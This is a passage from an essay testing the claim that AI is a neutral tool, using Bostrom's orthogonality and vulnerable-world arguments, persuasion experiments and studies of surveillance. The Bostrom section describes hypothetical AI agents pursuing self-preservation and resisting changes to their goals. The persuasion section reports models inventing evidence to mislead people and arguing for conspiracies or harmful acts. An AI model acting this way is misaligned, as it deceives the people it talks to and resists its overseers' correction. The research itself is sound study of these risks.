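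Pitt could say that a model's refusal is only an indirect result of its developer's decision. He counts designing and manufacturing among the decisions that express values, so he could count training too. But then the second step of the argument about progress fails, because it mentions only users. Two equally capable models with the same customers could have different effects because their developers made different choices. The step is more plausible for open-weight models, since anyone with the skill can retrain one to stop refusing.

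### Intelligence and goals

Even if models can have good dispositions, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Bostrom, gives a reason not to assume that more intelligent models will have better ones. Its orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a system could be brilliant at planning and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

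Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, a system could learn everything about human welfare and still not care about it. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

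Bostrom allows only small exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and goals are independent is only about what is possible. It does not imply that capable systems tend to have bad goals, and the training that makes a model more capable might also make it better behaved. But anyone who expects that needs evidence about the training, because intelligence alone does not guarantee good behavior. Bostrom adds in a footnote that this independence doesn't make goals easy to choose, since engineers might know how to build a superintelligent system without knowing how to make it respect human interests.

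The orthogonality thesis challenges the idea that AI only amplifies its users' aims, though it can sound like the claim that a capability has no aims. If a system can have goals of its own, greater capability may serve those instead. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and keeping their goals from changing, because these make almost any long-term goal easier to reach. His argument is mainly about agents far more intelligent than people and doesn't show that present models behave like this, but it does show how a system could pursue an aim that no user has.

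### Outcomes that nobody aimed at

Harm from failures and side effects counts against the claim that the user's aim determines whether an outcome is good or bad. The shop owner who had the wrong tax deadline, for example, wanted to pay on time. The political theorist Langdon Winner raised a broader objection in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, arguing that some technologies favour some political arrangements over others, whatever their users want.

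Winner thought a detail of the design sometimes does this. His famous example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. He claimed that the planner Robert Moses deliberately made them too low for buses, to keep Black people who relied on public transport away from the beaches. In other cases, Winner thought, the technology itself has this effect. Nuclear weapons, in his view, require a strict chain of command, so even a democracy that owns them must run part of its government on authoritarian lines. A city canRebuild a bridge to let buses through, but redesigning nuclear weapons would not remove the need to restrict who can launch them.

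Historians have disputed the story about Moses, but it can still serve as a reply to Pitt. Heyndels points out that the strong form of the neutrality thesis is that technological objects *cannot* embody moral values, which a merely possible bridge would be enough to refute. But a merely possible bridge isn't evidence of how often real technology embodies such values, and the benches are better evidence for that. The effect also doesn't require bad intent, since a bridge too low for buses keeps bus passengers out even if its builder only wanted to save concrete.

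This argument is usually debated using the example of guns, because of the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. A reply to Pitt, *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'*, describes a gun with a two-part trigger that needs adult-sized hands, which makes it harder for a child to kill anyone with it, whatever the child intends. *On Guns and other Devices* argues that a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly. That seems right, because people who own no gun must still consider the chance that a stranger has one. An essay published by the IEET, a technology think tank, adds that autonomous weapons can kill by themselves, so the slogan does not apply to them.

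Persily's maxim also assumes that people's goals stay the same, but a tool might change what its owner wants to do. Miller discusses this possibility and compares two experiences. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager made him feel like a superhero, and that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Miller himself carried an M-16 for about three years of military service, in a non-combat role, and felt as if he were carrying a heavy broomstick. Two anecdotes can't establish how common either reaction is, but they make it hard to assume that people use tools only for aims they already had. An employer who never thought of reading every staff message, because nobody had the time, may start to want to once software can do it overnight.

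The historian Melvin Kranzberg wrote that technology "is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, quote him and conclude that AI's effect on society depends on choices people make today. They complain that big technology companies are consolidating their control over AI, and they want people to reshape it so that it spreads power instead. In Winner's terms, they assume that this concentration is a design choice, like the height of a bridge, rather than something the technology requires, like the chain of command around a bomb, but they don't show that this is so. Kranzberg's remark doesn't help to decide the question, because a technology that isn't neutral could favour good outcomes or bad ones.

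### Who gains most

Persily's own example of the poor candidate counts against the claim that capability helps everyone in the same proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor challenger can afford two people to write campaign material and the incumbent can afford forty. If AI does the work of twenty more people for each candidate, the challenger's output rises elevenfold, from 2 to 22, while the incumbent's rises by half, from 40 to 60. AI does work that candidates used to have to pay people for, so the candidate with the least money gets the largest proportional gain.

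In other work, AI is useful only together with something that few people have, such as data, money or coercive power. Software that finds patterns in medical records does little for someone with no records. Some tasks need thousands of copies of a model running for weeks, which takes a lot of money. A program that identifies an anonymous critic is more useful to a police force, which can arrest the critic, than to a neighbour who is merely curious. States also have an advantage in data because they can often compel people and companies to hand it over.

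So a more capable model can narrow one gap and widen another. Narrowing a gap isn't always good, since the foreign intelligence officers gained something they had lacked, just as the poor candidate did. Some inequality is also deliberate, because a developer that refuses dangerous requests is trying to help some users less than others.

### When harm grows faster than good

Another invented example shows how heavily the result depends on the assumption that a better model multiplies good and harm by the same factor. Out of 1,000 users, 999 each do 1 unit of good, and one does 100 units of harm. The net benefit is 999 − 100 = 899. If a better model multiplies everything by ten, the good rises to 9,990 and the harm to 1,000, for a net benefit of 8,990.

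Even here, saying that the balance of good and harm stays the same is misleading, because the ratio stays at 9.99 to 1 but the difference becomes ten times as large. Someone who accepts every premise of the neutrality argument should therefore not be indifferent to progress, but should favour it if they believe that AI now does more good than harm and want it to stop if they believe the opposite.

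The result changes if harm grows with the square of capability while good grows in proportion. If capability has grown by a factor *k*, then

net benefit = 999*k* − 100*k*².

At ten times the original capability, the harm is 10,000 and the net benefit is −10.

| Capability | Good | Harm, if proportional | Net | Harm, if squared | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 100 | 899 | 100 | 899 |
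| 5 | 4,995 | 500 | 4,495 | 2,500 | 2,495 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 1,000 | 8,990 | 10,000 | −10 |

In the squared case, the net benefit nearly triples as capability grows fivefold, then falls as capability grows further. Someone who had watched AI become more beneficial during the first period might reasonably, but wrongly, expect the trend to continue.

Growth with the square of capability is plausible, because it takes only two effects that multiply. A fraudster who reaches ten times as many people and takes ten times as much from each does a hundred times the damage. A good doctor might also reach more patients and help each of them more. If good grew with the square of capability and harm only in proportion to it, the net benefit at ten times the capability would be 98,900. Both kinds of growth eventually meet limits, since victims have only so much money to lose and patients have only so many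 illnesses to cure.

The example also leaves out how people might respond. Suppose the other 999 users could stop half of the squared harm without giving up any of the good they do. The net benefit would then be 9,990 − 5,000 = 4,990, so the result would depend on how easily people can defend themselves. A more capable model might also attract a second or third harmful user who could do nothing with the old one. Capability indexes don't measure either effect, so both have to be studied in particular fields.

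### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In the squared case, one harmful user needed roughly a tenfold improvement to outweigh 999 others. At the extreme, a technology might let a few people do more harm than everyone else could make up for. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

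Bostrom's main illustration begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. Sooner or later it would have got out, and hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city, whether from hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, would do such a thing and that no threat of punishment would deter them.

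Bostrom's more general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

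If the hypothesis is true, improving people's aims would help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from such easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or a billion, so it is unclear whether civilisation could survive a thousand attackers or not even one. Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. If the range is five orders of magnitude, halving the number of attackers covers only 6 per cent of it, because a halving is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude.

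Some of his scenarios end in disaster even though no one wants destruction. If a nuclear first strike could disarm the other side completely, two frightened governments might each attack to avoid being attacked. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary people driving to work could together cause a catastrophe. An experiment might also go wrong in a way no one foresaw.

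One criticism of the urn metaphor is that some white balls may be defences against black ones, in which case drawing faster might be safer than drawing slowly. Bostrom accepts part of this, allowing that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable and that discoveries come in linked groups, as if strings joined some of the balls. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since even a long run of harmless inventions doesn't prove that the next one will be harmless. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

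A second doubt is whether any real weapon is as easy to make as the glass bomb. The drug-discovery model produced a list of toxic molecules, which is far from a stock of weapons. Bostrom considers weapons of intermediate difficulty. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, he thinks the great majority of cities might survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last no more than a few years. So the objection is stronger for some weapons than others, and it weakens wherever AI can supply skills that an attacker lacks.

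The fiercest criticism concerns Bostrom's remedies. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require much stronger global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. As an example of such policing, he describes a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI monitors the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such surveillance would make totalitarianism more likely, including a kind its subjects could never escape, though its author is openly unsure of the argument. Heavy policing might also radicalise people, adding to the number it is meant to catch.

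Bostrom also discusses the danger of despotism, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh it. He claims that the hypothesis gives people one considerable reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another post on the forum, accepts that Bostrom is weighing one consideration among many but argues that even this narrower claim is wrong.

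The tag would itself be a dual-use technology, since software that can recognise someone assembling a bomb could also recognise someone printing a leaflet. Bostrom calculates that monitoring all of humanity would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP, so a dictator monitoring one country would pay much less in total.

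## Persuasion that informs and persuasion that misleads

Persily's claim that AI helps good and bad actors alike is easier to test for persuasion than for most capabilities, because researchers can give the same model opposite instructions and measure how much it changes people's views in each direction. If true conclusions were much easier to argue for than false ones, more persuasive models would tend to leave people better informed. If not, whether people ended up better informed would depend mostly on who writes the instructions and what the model's developer allows.

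### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation changes their minds by deceiving them instead. A doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a vaccine is persuading, but one who invents a trial is manipulating, even if the vaccine works and the patient benefits. So manipulation can lead to true beliefs, and a persuader who is sincerely wrong can lead people to false ones.

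The line between informing and misleading is disputable in several places. People can mislead with true statements, which psychologists call paltering. A landlord might truthfully tell a prospective tenant that the last tenants stayed six years, but not mention that they complained about damp for two of those years. The tenant can inspect only the reason he was given. Making a friend feel guilty until he gives in involves no deception, but many people would call that manipulation too. It is also unclear whether people must be able to inspect the reasons in practice or only in principle, which matters for a chatbot that can produce 25 factual claims in a few minutes.

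The experiments measure how far people's beliefs move and how many of the model's claims are false, but readers have to decide which results count as manipulation.

### One model arguing both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, which left room to move in either direction. They then randomly assigned a language model to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five short messages and got at least 800 words back. An automated fact-check classified 91%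 of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading the participant.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The 1.5-point difference could be due to chance (95% interval −1.0 to 4.0). The second experiment had 814 participants and used GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied it, but the safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points in that group and fell by 12.9 when the model was told to argue against.

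The average changes were similar, but large changes were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory tended to convince people that it might be partly true, while arguing against it led a smaller number to mostly abandon it.

Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among participants the model had misled, and by 0.37 among the others. The misled participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger and said it had given them more new information. This may be because they had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that argued for the theory was agreeing with them. When the paper pools all four experiments, however, the model arguing against the theories gets the better ratings, and the paper does not explain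 the discrepancy. More worryingly, participants in the first experiment thought the two versions were about equally unbiased, although one version had made up much of its evidence.

The researchers then told the misled participants that the AI might have lied, and had a new instance of GPT-4o correct the false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, one participant's belief that the government controls people with chemtrails started at 49, rose to 99 after the first conversation and ended at 10. These results are good evidence that the new beliefs were not firmly held, but weaker evidence about what would happen outside the experiment, because the correcting model had the full transcript, including the first model's instructions, and began within minutes. People who pick up a false belief online seldom get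 a correction from someone who knows exactly what they read.

The largest asymmetry was in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the model had argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for a theory had much less effect. Two of the four models raised the share of favourable posts by 8 to 9 points, which just missed statistical significance, and a third had no detectable effect. The fourth mostly refused the task. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they believe, because sharing nonsense damages their reputation. If so, corrections would spread more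 easily than conspiracy theories, though nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

### An instruction to use only accurate claims

The third experiment, with 818 participants, repeated the second but changed the instructions. GPT-4o had previously been allowed to invent evidence, and now it had to persuade people with accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, belief rose by only 4.6 points, and the share of its claims that were plainly false dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%. When it argued against one, belief fell by 11.0 points, about as much as before. The team calls these results exploratory because it did not preregister this experiment separately, although the design copied one that it had preregistered.

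The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't do so. Often it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining 85%, it did as it was told but had less to work with. If *x* is the average increase in those conversations, then

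0.852*x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

so *x* is about 7.8 points, roughly two thirds of the 11.9 in the previous experiment. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the drop and the model's changes of side for about 3.

A rise of 7.8 points is still considerable for a model that was mostly telling the truth. When the researchers looked back at the second experiment, they found that belief had risen by 11.5 points even in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. The model had selected suggestive facts and left out the context, as the landlord did. Checking each claim individually would turn up little to object to, so it is not enough to catch this kind of misleading persuasion.

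For the fourth experiment, the researchers went back to allowing invented evidence and tried four newer models with their developers' ordinary safeguards.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as told | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
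| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of the conversations, and in 62.5% it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so using it to spread conspiracy theories would have backfired. The other three models were also among the most advanced of the time but mostly complied, so general capability doesn't explain the difference, which probably comes from OpenAI's training.

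When the model was unconstrained, Persily's maxim held up fairly well for average beliefs, because the model was about as useful for misleading people as for informing them. But this balance was easy to shift, so the maxim is a poor guide to what any particular model will do.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Among the three models in the table that complied, the one that told the fewest falsehoods moved people the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a much larger study also found that falsehoods were not what persuaded people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved agreement with a political statement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.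 Talking to a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

Model size mattered less than one might expect. Each tenfold increase in training computing power went with an extra 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but refined differently by OpenAI after the initial training, differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. The best of eight strategies was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive the different set-ups were.

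Persuasiveness was also easy to add. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the one that the second model rated highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist who can do this doesn't need a leading company's model and can avoid its safeguards.

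Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. Across all conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. Perhaps a model that has to supply more than 25 facts in one conversation runs out of accurate ones.

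The false claims look like a by-product, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. This suggests that an honest persuader loses little by sticking to the truth, as long as there are enough true claims to make. Both sides of most political questions have plenty, but few true claims support the idea that the moon landing was faked. This may be why telling a model to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracy theories but not its case against them.

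The facts strategy affects models differently. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that it slightly helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. They also compared chatbots with campaign videos. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points, and a video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, so participants gave far more attention to the chatbot, which had a whole conversation with them.

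The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers in nearly 20,000 text conversations. The models moved people's views about 5 points further than the human experts did, according to the summary in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), and also got people to give more real money to charity.

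Some of this skill is clearly useful. In Hopkins, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), a model discussed the 2020 American election with Republicans who believed claims that fraud had affected it. Across two experiments with 1,802 people, their confidence in the claims fell, most of all among those who had been surest. So correction doesn't work only on waverers like those in the conspiracy experiments.

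### Which models will argue for harmful positions

The research group FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. In its evaluation, described in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a model talks to a simulated person while a third model judges whether the tested model is attempting persuasion. In 2025, leading models nearly always refused to help with a serious crime when asked directly, but many would readily try to talk someone into committing one.

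*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. On indefensible topics such as mass murder and human trafficking, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini 3 Pro was set to reason for longer, its rate fell to about 25%.

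Kowal and colleagues report in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro became much less willing to argue for harm after they shared their findings with Google. The more capable Gemini model that followed was more willing again. Developers evidently have to secure this restraint anew with each release, and these results may not hold for current models, since the models tested have had successors.

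FAR.AI's test measures whether a model will try to persuade, not whether it succeeds, because it would be unethical to test how many real people a model could talk into terrorism. The results depend heavily on the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to promote conspiracy theories or the undermining of human control only 15 to 20% of the time. This is consistent with Costello's experiment, in which its successor, Opus 4.6, readily argued for conspiracy theories. Developers seem to have made models refuse to promote violence and abuse, but not ordinary falsehoods.

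### Influence campaigns and election advertising

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI exposed two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Neither relied on having models talk to as many people as possible, though one might expect propagandists to do that if models are this persuasive. OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, they were the first it had reported as high-impact.

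The Russian operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They set up a fake research centre and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was original research by these employees. The operators used ChatGPT to fabricate leaked documents and to write scripts for audio recordings, some of which led to official denials. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors.

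One of those reports described the campaign's greatest success. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one such event took place. A Polish news site reported on it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed barring Bandera's admirers from entry. The trick depended on impersonation and would have been possible without AI. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are a poor measure of what they achieved.

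The Iranian campaign relied more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that real publications would accept.

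The comments failed because, as Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told Michigan Public (2024) when the company exposed some earlier campaigns, AI makes content easy to produce but doesn't put it in front of people in a credible way. The articles reached readers because editors published them to an existing audience. OpenAI concluded that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier. OpenAI can only report on campaigns that used its products and that it caught, so it might miss a more careful one. No one measured whether the readers changed their minds.

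Domestic politicians already have an audience or can pay to reach one. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican party were behind 90% of the advertisements. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, mainly because campaigns had spent so little before. The ratio implies that they spent at most about $62,000 on such advertisements in 2024.

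Much of what is known about these advertisements comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an American group that tracks political advertising. It had counted 164 by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026) and 220 by the middle of October (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Both counts are minimums and include advertisements that only partly used AI. The uses ranged from replacements for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). More than 70% of the videos did not disclose that they used AI.

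The spending total includes both undisclosed pictures of generic factories, which deceive viewers about very little, and speeches the candidate never gave, which almost anyone would call manipulation. It also includes the cost of showing the advertisements, and campaigns would have spent some of that money on conventional ones anyway. There is reason to doubt that AI made the advertisements much more effective. In 59 randomised experiments, the political scientists Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found that political advertisements have small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. AI may have made these advertisements cheaper to produce, but they were still one-way messages, which were less persuasive than conversation in Hackenburg's experiments. Campaigns also tried AI that could hold a conversation by text message, sometimes to persuade, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts,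 now powered by AI*.

### From one conversation to a whole population

Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power in the studies has not appeared in the real world. The best evidence on why comes from a field experiment, Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever it came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of that group then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

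The two treatments differed in who chose the subject as well as in secrecy. Participants in the open conversation had to discuss the policy, whereas the quiet chatbot had to wait for them to mention it, and most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The result therefore shows how little hidden persuasion reaches people when they choose the subject, as they normally do, but it isn't evidence that they resist such persuasion.

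A laboratory result has to pass through several such filters before it affects a population. Roughly,

average shift = share of people who have the conversation × immediate shift × share of the shift that lasts.

An experiment measures how much a conversation shifts the people who take part, but not how many would choose to, because participants are paid. When Hackenburg's team followed up with some participants after a month, between 36 and 42% of the effect remained. Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of voters, an invented figure, to discuss politics with its chatbot for nine minutes. If their opinions shift by 9.4 points at first and 40% of that lasts, the average shift across all voters is 0.02 × 9.4 × 0.4, or less than a tenth of a point. Opponents with their own chatbot could cancel some of that. The people who agree to talk may also be the campaign's supporters already, and a change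 in opinion on a policy need not change anyone's vote.

The calculation is different for a company that controls a chatbot people already use every day, or a government that dictates what models may say, because neither needs to recruit anyone. Kalla's quiet chatbot is the closest test of this case. A shift of 1 point is small but could matter in a close vote if a large part of the electorate used the same chatbot. The experiment covered one policy over eight weeks, so it can't show what years of slanted answers on many subjects would do.

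The average change in opinion is the wrong measure for some harms. If a terrorist recruiter used a chatbot to talk to 100,000 people and won over three of them, public opinion would barely change, but the group would have three new recruits.

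## Surveillance and censorship

A recruiter looking for three converts among 100,000 people has much the same task as a government looking for three dissidents among them. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common assumption that AI helps the government more because an autocrat can use it without answering to courts, newspapers or voters. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* that she expects AI to resemble social media, which sometimes helped protesters and sometimes aided repression. The best evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces dissent comes from a technology older than today's chatbots.

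### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it works. From a database of news reports, they took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. They matched these with nearly three million government contracts, about 28,000 of which were between public security agencies and makers of facial-recognition software. One of these contracts was for a system to cover at least 30 million people, ordered by a police department in Heilongjiang province.

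The team compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how far figures typically lie from their average), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local economic slump, might still have caused both the unrest and the police spending, so the team used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious effect on a police department's software budget. A statistical procedure selected the weather conditions that best predicted where unrest would break out, given that it was also breaking out elsewhere in China that day. Using only the unrest that the weather predicted, the team found a larger effect, of 0.35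 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method would fail if bad weather changed police spending in some other way, such as by hurting the local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue made almost no difference.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the software look as if it caused unrest. The team instead measured how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in prefectures that already owned more or less of the technology. Leaving out the smaller terms, they estimated that

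unrest = 0.92*W* − 0.23(*W* × *A*).

When the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, unrest rises by 0.92 if the police had bought an average amount of facial recognition by the previous quarter. If they had bought one standard deviation more than average, unrest rises by only 0.69, a quarter less. The estimated reduction is imprecise, with a 95% interval running from almost none to about half.

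Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies had no clear effect of this kind. That counts against the explanation that well-run prefectures simply have more AI and less unrest. But unlike the weather, a prefecture's stock of AI is not random, so some other difference between prefectures could still explain part of the result.

High-resolution cameras alone had no detectable effect on unrest, but police stocks of cameras and facial recognition together cut the effect of the weather on unrest by half or more. Apparently it also matters whether the police can identify people, since cameras alone should have kept some people at home if feeling watched were enough. The study measures what people did, not why, so it can't separate the protests that fear prevented from those the police prevented by arresting the organisers.

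Beraja and colleagues claim that AI contributes to China's political stability, but not that it is the main reason for it. They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. About five of the ten products were for commercial customers such as shops. Contracts with other government agencies in the same places increased innovation less, perhaps because police contracts gave companies access to more data.

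So dual use ran in both directions. Police bought a commercial technology to control protest, and their purchases then improved the commercial products. Contracts that helped the police recognise demonstrators also led to better software for shopkeepers to recognise customers.

### Surveillance in democracies, and help from chatbots

Democracies use such tools too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six systems from the first idea to daily use. It covers American number-plate readers, British police vans with live facial recognition, and a Dutch system for screening welfare applications. It also covers Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected militants as targets, a Chinese platform that flags people in Xinjiang for investigation, and Sfera, which recognises faces on the Moscow metro.

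The researchers found that the features that make repression easier were much the same in democracies and autocracies, though they appeared in different combinations. The researchers had expected large differences. Police used data that other government bodies had collected for administrative purposes. The law left gaps, systems recorded traits that identified vulnerable groups, and staff who were supposed to check the software's output often didn't. Centralised systems run by security services tended to escape formal oversight, while fragmented systems spread responsibility so widely that nobody was accountable for the result.

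The six cases show that elections alone don't remove these features. They can't show how common the features are, because they were chosen partly for already counting as surveillance, predictive policing or information control.

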